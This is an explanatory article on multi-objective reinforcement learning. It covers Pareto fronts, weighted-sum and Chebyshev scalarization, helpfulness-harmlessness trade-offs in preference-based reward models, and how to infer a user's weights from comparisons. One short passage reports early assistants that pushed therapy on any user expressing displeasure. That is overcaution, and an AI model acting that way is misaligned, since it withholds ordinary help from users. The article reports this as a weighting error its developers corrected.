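# Learning One Weighting of Conflicting Values or the Whole Pareto Front

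## Conflicting values as several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most work in the field uses a single number, but many tasks have several goals, and these can conflict. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir whose operators want to supply farms with water and also avoid floods. The fuller they keep the reservoir for the irrigation season, the greater the risk of overflow. The developers of an AI assistant face a similar conflict when they want it to help its users but not to help them hurt anyone.

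Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each value a separate reward. Someone still has to judge how much of one value to give up for another, either before or after training. Developers can ask people questions until they know the right balance, then train one program to follow it. Or they can train a collection of programs that covers every balance anyone might reasonably want, and leave the choice among them for later.

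### Reward vectors and what they leave open

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a probability for each starting state, a reward for every step, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) define the multi-objective version by changing only the reward, which becomes a vector, a list with one number for each objective. Each objective is one of the conflicting values.

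A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A deterministic policy leaves nothing to chance. Following a policy π produces a stream of reward vectors r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the policy's value vector is their expected discounted total:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E denotes the average over all random outcomes. The result has one entry per objective, here the expected irrigation and the expected flood damage avoided.

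With a single objective, these totals are numbers, so any two policies can be ranked. With two objectives, one policy can be ahead on the first and behind on the second, and the model does not determine which is better. One policy is still clearly better if its value vector Pareto-dominates the other's, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable value vector dominates. (Roijers and colleagues use the term for the policies themselves, which makes a difference only when several policies share a value vector.) From any point on the front, improving on one objective means doing worse on another.

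Choosing a point on the front takes more information, and the usual form for that information is a scalarization, a function that turns a value vector into one number. Hayes and colleagues call it a utility function. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Linear scalarization lets a developer who knows the weights use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so the developer can collapse each reward vector into a single number as it arrives. If the weights are unknown, the developer can aim for a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every possible weighting. This set is often much smaller than the full set of undominated policies, because one policy can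 be best for a range of weights.

### An assistant with four policies

Suppose developers score an assistant on helpfulness and harmlessness, and only four deterministic policies are available. Policy A answers every request and policy B refuses every request. C and D fall between them, and D is more cautious than C. The figures below are invented for illustration. The last three columns give the weighted sum of the two scores for three values of w, where w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w is the weight on harmlessness.

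| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** |
| B | 0 | 1 | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.525 | 0.39 |

None of the four policies dominates another. Ranked from most to least helpful, they are A, C, D, B. The ranking by harmlessness is the reverse, so in any pair each policy is better on one objective. If these are the only policies available, all four value vectors lie on the Pareto front.

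For any weight w, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.6, because both its entries are 0.6. A is therefore best when w is above 0.6, B is best when w is below 0.4, and C is best in between, with ties at the two boundaries. D scores 0.75 − 0.45w and never comes first, even though nothing dominates it, because weighted sums cannot pick out every undominated option. A, B and C together form a convex coverage set.

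The example also shows why it is hard to control behavior by setting weights. Moving w from 0.41 to 0.59 changes nothing, but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces C with A and drops harmlessness from 0.6 to zero. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power station, where an engineer cannot count on doubling the output by doubling the reward for it. Anyone who sets the weights without seeing the policies has to guess what behavior will result, and often what other people prefer.

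### How comparisons turn into one reward

No instrument measures helpfulness directly, so developers who want a reward for it usually fit one to people's judgments. They show people two outcomes and ask which is better, which is called a comparison query. They then train a reward model, a function that scores outcomes, to agree with the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this method to modern deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the program trained on the network's scores instead of a hand-written reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula.

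The link between scores and choices is almost always the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by two statisticians. In the notation that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, if r(y) is the score of a response y, then the chance that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

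The chance depends only on the lead in score. It is 50 percent with no lead, about 73 percent with a lead of 1, and about 88 percent with a lead of 2. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−lead)) to a penalty, where the lead is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. A comparison adds about 0.13 if the preferred response is ahead by 2 and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

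All this assumes that each response gets a single score, which is where the trade-off enters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which someone asks an assistant how to become a serial killer. Of two responses, one is more complete and better organized, and the other does less harm. People who rank the responses on each criterion separately will put them in opposite orders, but a single score has to place one above the other. In the four-policy example, suppose people mostly prefer C's behavior to A's. If the fitted score is a weighted sum of the two objectives, its weight on helpfulness is now below 0.6, and further comparisons would narrow the range, even though nobody specified a weight.

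Annotators may also disagree with each other. Halpern and colleagues describe the fitted reward as "implicitly fixing tradeoffs among competing values", because fitting penalizes a conflict between annotators in the same way as a careless click and produces a single number. Some annotators may have no preference. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors answer that they could not compare two clips, then left those answers out of the data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that such an answer can be informative because it shows where the objectives conflict.

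Helpfulness and harmlessness make a good test case because researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons for each of them separately. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tasks. In one, workers picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other kind, which means they tended to prefer the wrong response.

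Bai and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the harmlessness part of the penalty by a factor λ between 1 and 10. Both settings act as a weighting, but no simple formula converts λ to w, because λ affects how the model fits the data rather than weighting a finished value vector. Larger models were less sensitive to λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5 percent for the largest, with 52 billion.

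Early versions of the assistants recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had put too much weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The engineers were choosing a trade-off between the two by adjusting a training setting until the output seemed acceptable.

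More recent evidence suggests that the two objectives also interfere with each other inside the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. They counted how many of the test items that at least one specialized model got right the mixed model also got right. The average was 57 percent on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because it compares the mixed model with the combined successes of the specialized models. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the results of Bai and colleagues give some reason to expect less interference at larger sizes. A large reward model may recognize both qualities very well, but it still returns a single score that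 already fixes the trade-off between them.

### Stating preferences before, during or after training

Decision analysis, the study of how to help people with complicated choices, has older names for methods based on when a person states their preferences. In a priori methods, the person does so before the optimization. In a posteriori methods, they do so afterwards, once the optimization has produced a range of good solutions. In interactive methods, they do so during the optimization, repeatedly looking at a candidate, saying what should improve, and getting a new one. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) applies the first two terms to reinforcement learning and reports that most multi-objective research has been on a posteriori methods. Other papers, such as *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), distinguish single-policy methods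 for known weights from multi-policy methods for unknown ones. In practice, the boundary between a priori and interactive methods is loose. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected their comparisons while the program was still learning, but still ended up with one policy.

The right kind of method depends on who knows what and when. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three scenarios, using the example of a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low.

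- **Unknown weights.** Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. Computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies once, in advance, and use each day's price to pick the best one.
- **Decision support.** No one can state the weights at any point. A new train line might speed up travel but spoil a beautiful view, or the decision might rest with a committee whose members want different things. The algorithm supplies a set of policies, and people choose from it by looking at what each would achieve.
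- **Known weights.** The weights are there from the start, and one policy is enough. If the scalarization is linear, ordinary methods will find it. If it is not, the scalarized rewards may no longer add up over time, and the problem can still call for special algorithms.

Asking people questions before training is an attempt to turn either of the first two scenarios into the third. Roijers and colleagues say this is difficult because stating a weight requires judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues later added three scenarios, mostly about unsettled preferences. In one, the system learns about the user and the environment at the same time. In another, preferences change over time, as when a new government inherits a long program of military purchases. In the last, users review their chosen policy before it runs,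 and may change their minds or discover that an objective is missing.

Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same division to AI systems that serve people with different values. They write that a single policy is enough if the utility function is known and fixed, and that otherwise the system can learn a set of policies, from which one can be selected at run time. Roijers and colleagues concede that computing a whole set takes more computation than computing one policy. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) points out that the dataset must also support a near-optimal policy for every weighting in a continuum instead of just one.

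To postpone the choice, the developers of the four-policy assistant would train A, B and C and show people what each does. If they asked about w first, they would train only one of the three, and to pick it they would need to know only whether w is below 0.4, above 0.6 or in between. But those two thresholds come from the value vectors, which the developers learn only by training the policies. Until then, they cannot tell when they know w precisely enough to stop asking.

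## What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

A developer who does not know the right weights could train one policy for each of many weightings and offer people the collection. A short proof shows that every policy in the collection would be a reasonable choice, but the collection can omit policies that someone would want. Whether it omits any depends mostly on whether policies may act at random.

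Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no available policy has a value vector that dominates its own. Suppose that π has the highest weighted sum for some weights that are all above zero, and that another policy π′ dominates it. Then π′ is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Multiplying each objective by its positive weight keeps these inequalities intact, and adding them up gives

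w · V(π′) > w · V(π)

But π had the highest weighted sum, so no such π′ can exist, and π is Pareto-optimal.

The proof requires every weight to be positive. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example with two options, worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). The first option dominates the second, but the two tie when all the weight is on the first objective. The second option is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on every objective.

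### Why no weighting selects D

The converse is false, because a deterministic policy can be Pareto-optimal without having the highest weighted sum for any weights. Policy D from the assistant example is one such policy. Its weighted sum is at least as high as C's only when w is at most 1/3, and at least as high as B's only when w is at least 5/11, or about 0.45.

A point on the Pareto front is supported if some weighting selects it and unsupported otherwise. A, B and C are supported and D is not. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing w tilts the line. Maximizing the sum means moving the line as far up and to the right as possible while it still touches an available point. D lies slightly below the straight line from B to C, so at any tilt the line can move past D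 and still touch B or C.

Someone may still prefer an unsupported policy. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The site with both has less to extract, and there may be no pair of mineral prices at which it is the most profitable. The owner might choose it anyway so that the clients for each mineral get something.

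### What randomization adds

The developer could also toss a coin at the start of each run (one complete pass through the task) and follow B on heads and C on tails. Because a value vector is an average over random outcomes, this policy's vector is the average of (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), which is (0.3, 0.8). This dominates D's (0.3, 0.75), as does the vector from any coin that selects C with a probability between 50 and 62.5 percent.

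Some mixtures are poor choices. For example, tossing a coin between A and B gives (0.5, 0.5), which C dominates. Roijers and colleagues note that the policies in a mixture should be neighbors on the outer edge of the graph.

A policy can sometimes get the same benefit without randomness by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper, a program repeatedly picks one of three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always picking the third action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the first two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). This works only if the task lets the program act repeatedly and the program keeps track of which of the two it picked last.

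The coin toss is a special case of a general theorem. If policies may randomize, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, finitely many corners and no dents. Every corner is the value vector of a deterministic policy. In the example, the polytope is triangle ABC, with D inside it, and the Pareto front consists of sides BC and CA.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the theorem using the expected number of times a policy chooses each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. These counts must satisfy a set of linear equations, because a program can leave a state only as often as it enters it. The possible counts form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each visit earns a fixed expected reward on each objective, so the value vector is a linear function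 of the counts. A linear function maps a polytope to a polytope, so the achievable value vectors also form one.

Each point on the front therefore has the highest weighted sum for some strictly positive weights. In Grand-Clément's argument, we start with a Pareto-optimal value vector R and maximize the unweighted sum of the objectives over all vectors that are no worse than R on any objective. R is the only such vector. Linear programming theory then gives a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for the "no worse" condition on each objective i. If we weight each objective by 1 + λᵢ, R still has the highest sum when we drop the conditions. For (0.3, 0.8), the multipliers are 0 and 0.5, so the weights are 1 and 1.5, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. At w = 0.4, the coin toss between B and C scores 0.6, the highest available.

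Several groups have proved versions of this result. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, showed that the achievable set is convex for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They wrote that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular, and that this was the main reason for distrusting weighted sums. Qiu and colleagues proved that the set is a polytope in tasks of fixed length. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved the same for discounted tasks that can start in any state. Roijers and colleagues had already drawn the practical conclusion in 2013 that a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough if people accept choosing between whole policies at random, because mixtures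 of its members supply the rest of the front.

The policy can randomize during a run, so the developer does not need to toss a coin at the start of each one. Li and colleagues found that deterministic policies at neighboring corners almost always differ in their action at just one state, and used this fact to trace the front from corner to corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows how to reach any point between two such corners by randomizing at that state alone. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits the state. If the first policy visits it twice as often as the second, an even mixture of their results requires choosing the first policy's action there two-thirds of the time.

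These proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They also assume the same transition probabilities for every objective, so they cover conflicts over what is desirable but not over what an action will lead to. Grand-Clément gives an example with two rival models of the world. The only stationary policy that gets the top score of 1 in the first model gets 0 in the second, while a policy that remembers its earlier action gets 1 in the first and 2 in the second. With rival models, even maximizing an equally weighted sum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all such problems.

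### Ties along the front

A policy can be among the best for some weighting without being the one that training returns. Suppose a user wants as much harmlessness as possible but requires an average helpfulness of 0.8. The best policy chooses A or C with equal probability, which gives average scores of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. It maximizes the weighted sum only at w = 0.6, where A, C and every mixture of the two tie, so no weighting singles out the policy the user wants.

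Lu, Herman and Yu point out that this is typical. Almost every weighting leads to a corner of the front. The exceptions require weights too exact to find in practice, and even with those weights, optimization returns an arbitrary policy from the tied set. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also favor deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all of the front.

To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a strength α times the entropy of the policy's choice, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. This rounds off the front, so that each weighting has exactly one best value vector and a small change in the weights moves it only a little. We can apply this to the assistant by treating the four policies as four actions and setting α to 0.1. As w rises from 0.6 to 0.7, helpfulness now climbs smoothly from 0.69 to 0.85, and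 w = 0.66 gives about (0.80, 0.27). That is 0.03 less harmlessness than the ideal coin toss gives, because the policy puts some probability on B and D. A stronger bonus makes learning steadier but gives up more of the original reward. On a simulated hopping robot, Lu, Herman and Yu found that the highest setting they tried, 0.8, lowered final performance.

### Chebyshev scalarization

Another option is to replace the weighted sum. Chebyshev scalarization, which many papers spell Tchebycheff, starts from an ideal point z that lists the best achievable score on each objective separately. It then judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from that point,

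maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

and prefers the policy for which this number is smallest.

For the assistant, z is (1, 1), because A is perfectly helpful and B is perfectly harmless. Let v be the weight on the shortfall in helpfulness and 1 − v the weight on the shortfall in harmlessness. With v = 0.25, D's shortfalls of 0.7 and 0.25 become 0.175 and 0.1875, and its score is the larger of these, 0.1875. B, C and A score 0.25, 0.3 and 0.75, so D has the lowest score and is the best of the four deterministic policies. The table gives the range of weights for which each policy wins under each of the two methods.

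| Policy | Weighted sum: weight on helpfulness | Chebyshev: weight on helpfulness shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| B | below 0.4 | below 0.2 |
| D | never | 0.2 to 0.36 |
| C | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| A | above 0.6 | above 0.71 |

On the graph, points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right angle instead of a straight line, so the corner can pick out a single point in a dent or on a flat side of the front. With mixtures allowed, v = 7/9 selects only (0.8, 0.3), because the weighted shortfalls are equal there and any move along the front makes one of them larger. Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable Chebyshev weights can single out every value vector on the front, and recommend the method because it gives users more control. But calculating v = 7/9 required knowing that 0.3 was the most harmlessness available at a helpfulness of 0.8, so a developer who has not yet mapped the front would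 have to guess the weight.

The method can also return a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Grand-Clément shows this for a closely related method that maximizes the lowest objective, under which (1, 1) and (1, 2) tie. Roijers and colleagues give a version that breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the summed shortfalls.

A program also cannot apply the formula one step at a time. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a reward of (0, 3) followed by one of (3, 0), with equal weights, no discounting and an ideal point of (3, 3). The total matches the ideal point and has no shortfall, but scoring the steps separately would penalize the policy with a weighted shortfall of 1.5 at each step.

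Experimental results are mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take weights as an input, reports that a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula worked most reliably when the front had deep dents. The program had to estimate the ideal point during training because it was not known in advance. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the Chebyshev formula with the weighted sum in small discrete environments. Chebyshev did better in one experiment and the weighted sum in another, and many weightings produced policies that the program had already found.

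Reaching points that a weighted sum misses is useful only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) applies Chebyshev scalarization to a search over agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and instructions. In one of its security coding tests, the Pareto front contained two harnesses early in the search, but by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives.

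### How many policies a non-linear user needs

The user who requires a helpfulness of 0.8 has a non-linear scalarization, since no fixed exchange rate between the two objectives describes what they want. There are endless other non-linear scalarizations. Luo and Pappas proved in April 2026 that a developer who postpones choosing one needs to prepare surprisingly little, provided the scalarization is strictly increasing, meaning its result rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. With K objectives, the best policy is then Pareto-optimal and is a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

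The first half of the proof uses the same argument as for weighted sums. If another policy dominated the best one, a strictly increasing scalarization would rank that policy higher, which is a contradiction. For the second half, the Pareto front lies on the surface of a polytope in K dimensions, so each of its flat pieces has at most K − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a flat piece of d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 of its corners. Every point on the front is therefore a mixture of at most K corners, each of which is a deterministic policy.

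With two objectives, mixing two policies is enough. Suppose the user's scalarization is harmlessness, plus a hundredth of helpfulness, minus ten times any shortfall in helpfulness below 0.8. This function is strictly increasing, and its best policy is the even mixture of A and C. A user with a different scalarization might need another mixture, or C alone, but would never need D.

Those corners are all supported, so any convex coverage set includes policies with their value vectors. A developer can therefore train the set for linear users and serve non-linear users by mixing its policies. Similarly, in an earlier classification by Roijers and colleagues, a developer needs a set covering the whole Pareto front, including unsupported points, only if users may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic.

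The theorem does not provide a way to find the right mixture, which still requires knowing the user's scalarization or letting the user look at the options. Luo and Pappas prove it for long-run average costs in finite tasks where every stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. The geometric argument also works for discounted rewards when the achievable set is a polytope. The argument assumes that the user judges a policy by its averages.

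### One run or the average of many

A user may care about the outcome of each run rather than the average. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses the example of a medical treatment that trades a better chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, which can be bad even when the average over all patients is good.

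Let R be the vector of total rewards from a single run, and let u be the user's scalarization. There are two ways to judge a policy:

- **Utility of the average:** u(E[R]). Average the results over many runs, then apply u. Researchers call this the scalarized expected return.
- **Average utility:** E[u(R)]. Apply u to each run, then average. This is the expected scalarized return.

The utility of the average return and the average utility are equal when u is a weighted sum. When u is non-linear they can differ, and *AETDICE* (2026) notes that they lead to different kinds of optimal policy. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the utility of the average is right for someone who benefits from many runs of a policy, and average utility is right for someone who depends on a single run. A company whose assistant handles millions of conversations might therefore reasonably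 use the utility of the average, while average utility better suits a person who has one urgent question and gets one answer.

This distinction can make D the best choice. Suppose that each deterministic policy earns exactly its listed scores in every run, and that the user wants as much harmlessness as possible with a helpfulness of at least 0.3. If the requirement applies to the average, the coin toss between B and C is best, at (0.3, 0.8). If it applies to every run, the coin toss is unacceptable, because half the time it follows B, which has a helpfulness of 0. C and D both meet the requirement in every run, and D is the best choice because its harmlessness is 0.75, compared with 0.6 for C.

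A coin toss between two policies has an average utility halfway between theirs, so it can never do better than the better of the two. A user who depends on single runs therefore gains nothing from the mixtures that fill in the Pareto front. Value vectors also lack information this user needs. A coin toss between A and B has the same value vector as a policy that earns (0.5, 0.5) every time, but someone who needs some of both qualities in each run would accept only the steady policy. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* proposes a separate form of dominance for such users.

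A non-linear u also makes training harder. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward now and the value of what follows. A non-linear u does not split this way, and the best action can depend on what the program has already earned. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the user cares only about the lower of two totals. The program must choose between a final reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has earned (3, 3) so far, it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has earned (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because taking (4, 4) would give (9, 4), where the lower total is 4.

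*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, applying u to the reward at every step and adding up the results. This suits a user who wants to prevent dangerous combinations at every moment, such as a robot moving fast while close to a person. It also restores the sum that ordinary algorithms need.

### The dispute over non-convex fronts

Despite the convexity theorem, recent papers often state that weighted sums miss part of the front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that fixed weights "provably fail" on non-convex Pareto fronts, which have dents. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) calls linear methods "theoretically incapable" of finding solutions there, but adds that the standard Chebyshev formula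 often makes training unstable. Lu, Herman and Yu, however, conclude that linear scalarization "is not the bottleneck".

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which policies are available. Everyone agrees that if a front has a dent, no fixed weighting selects the points inside it. Deterministic policies can leave dents, as D shows, but the full set of randomized policies cannot, at least in a finite task. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues for their claim, but the survey finds unsupported policies necessary only if policies must be deterministic. Language models normally sample their words, so the survey's result does not settle whether they need unsupported policies.

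Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that a language model's scores are a highly non-convex function of its parameters. This alone does not put a dent in the Pareto front, because such a function can still produce a convex set of scores. But a neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent some policies, and then dents can appear.

Suppose an assistant writes each reply in two halves. The reply earns (1, 0) if both halves answer the question, (0, 1) if both refuse, and (0, 0) if one half answers and the other refuses. The network has one adjustable number p, the chance of answering, which applies to each half independently. Its value vector is therefore (p², (1 − p)²). At p = 0.5 this is (0.25, 0.25), while a single coin toss for the whole reply would earn (0.5, 0.5). No setting of p dominates another, so all of them are on the network's own front. But for every w the weighted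 sum is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, so no weighting selects anything in between. A network whose second half could depend on its first would not have this problem. Each word a real language model writes does depend on the earlier ones, so any dents in its front would have to come from subtler limits.

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained language models to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and compared three fixed weightings with methods that adjust the rewards during training. One of these methods, which increases the reward whenever the model extends the front found so far, had better average scores on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons. This does not show that the front has dents, because a policy that truly maximizes a positive weighted sum cannot be dominated by any other policy the same network can represent. If the adjusted training produced a dominating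 policy, and the test scores reflect the rewards used in training, then the fixed-weight run had stopped short of its own maximum. That is evidence of difficult optimization and a good reason to adjust rewards during training.

A developer who runs into a dent in the Pareto front can get around it simply by keeping two trained networks and choosing between them at random for each conversation. This works with any architecture, provided that users care about averages.

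## Finding one person's weights from comparisons

Suppose the developers of the four-policy assistant ask their one user about the trade-off before they optimize. The user weighs helpfulness against harmlessness in some fixed proportion and cannot state it as a number, but can say which of two policies is better. The developers want to find the weights, or at least the best policy, with as few questions as possible.

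### How an answer cuts the space of weights

A user with weights w prefers a policy with value vector x to one with value vector y when w · x is larger than w · y, or equivalently when

w · (x − y) > 0

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) therefore treats a comparison query as the single vector x − y. The weights at which the two policies tie form a plane perpendicular to this vector. The user's answer shows which side of the plane their weights are on, but not how far they are from it.

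With two objectives, the possible weights form a line from w = 0 to w = 1, where w is the weight on helpfulness. The plane crosses this line at one point. The difference between A and C is (0.4, −0.6), so they tie at w = 0.6, and a user who prefers A must have a weight above 0.6. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one objective. A choice between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) cuts the triangle in half, along the line from the third corner to the middle of the opposite side.

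Methods that work this way are called polyhedral because the set that remains after several cuts is a polyhedron. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a version in which a modeler uses the remaining set to design each new query. Ideally, the next cut goes through the middle of that set.

Even with ideal cuts, finding the weights takes a minimum number of questions. To know k weights to within ε, the developers must distinguish roughly (1/ε)^(k−1) small regions. If each question has three possible answers (the first policy, the second, or a tie), n questions can distinguish at most 3ⁿ regions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument of this kind to show that every method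 needs at least a constant multiple of k log(1/ε) questions.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the number of questions. The assistant's four policies make six pairs, and all six cuts fall between w = 1/3 and w = 0.6. If users make no mistakes, users with w = 0.61 and w = 0.99 will give the same answers to every question about these pairs. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove more generally that for many ways of collecting pairs passively, no reasonable number of error-free answers is enough to recover the weights, even though predicting the answers to more pairs from the same source is easy. But a developer who can choose the pairs can recover the weights efficiently.

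Users' mistakes can help reveal their weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user with w = 0.99 picks A over C about 60 percent of the time and the user with w = 0.61 just over 50 percent, so repeated questions would eventually tell them apart. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier proof that developers can recover weights from such answers if the pairs vary enough in every direction.

### Measuring one policy against another

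In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) construct new policies to compare, so that they can choose where each comparison divides the set of possible weights. They assume that the program can always "do nothing" and earn zero on every objective. Following policy A with probability 1/2 and otherwise doing nothing is then worth exactly half as much as A, whatever the weights. If the user finds this diluted A just as good as policy B, then A is worth twice as much as B. The researchers suggest using the same method to recommend coffee beans, by diluting the coffee with water.

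The algorithm begins by choosing a benchmark policy. For each of the k objectives, the developers compute a specialist, the policy that does best on that objective alone. They ask the user to compare two specialists, then compare the winner with the next one, until every specialist has been considered. The last winner is the benchmark, π₁, and it is worth at least about 1/k as much to the user as their ideal policy. The ideal policy does no better on any objective than that objective's specialist, so it cannot be worth more to the user than all k specialists put together. At least one specialist must therefore be worth at least 1/k as much as the ideal policy. The benchmark has to be valuable because the algorithm measures the other policies as multiples of it, and even a small error in comparing values would be large relative to a tiny benchmark.

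Next, the developers add policies until their value vectors span the space, meaning that adding and subtracting multiples of these vectors can produce any achievable value vector. The specialists may not be enough, for example if one policy is the best on two objectives. At each stage, the developers add the policy whose value vector extends farthest in a direction at right angles to all the value vectors they have so far. They can compute this without asking the person any questions.

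The developers look for the farthest policy because the user may not notice small differences. Suppose the benchmark is worth (1, 0), the next policy is worth (1, 0.02), and the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The policies differ in value by 0.006. If the user cannot tell them apart, the developers will conclude that the second objective has no weight. This error matters a great deal if some other policy scores 1 on that objective. If no policy can score more than 0.02, the error has almost no effect on the choice, and the proof of the algorithm's guarantee relies on this.

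The developers then estimate the ratio of each other policy's value to the benchmark's. They guess a ratio α and ask the user to compare the policy with the benchmark played with probability α. The guess was too high if the user prefers the benchmark played this way, and too low if the user prefers the other policy. Each answer halves the range of possible ratios, and the search stops when the user cannot tell which option is better. For guesses above 1, the developers instead play the other policy with probability 1/α and the benchmark with certainty.

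Finally, they solve for the weights. Each ratio gives a linear equation,

w · V(πᵢ) = αᵢ (w · V(π₁))

A set of k policies gives k − 1 of these equations, and the last equation is that the weights sum to one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find the best policy for the resulting weights.

### A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3

Suppose the assistant's user has hidden weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and cannot notice a difference in weighted value of 0.01 or less. The two specialists, A and B, are worth 0.7 and 0.3 to this user, and their value vectors already span the space.

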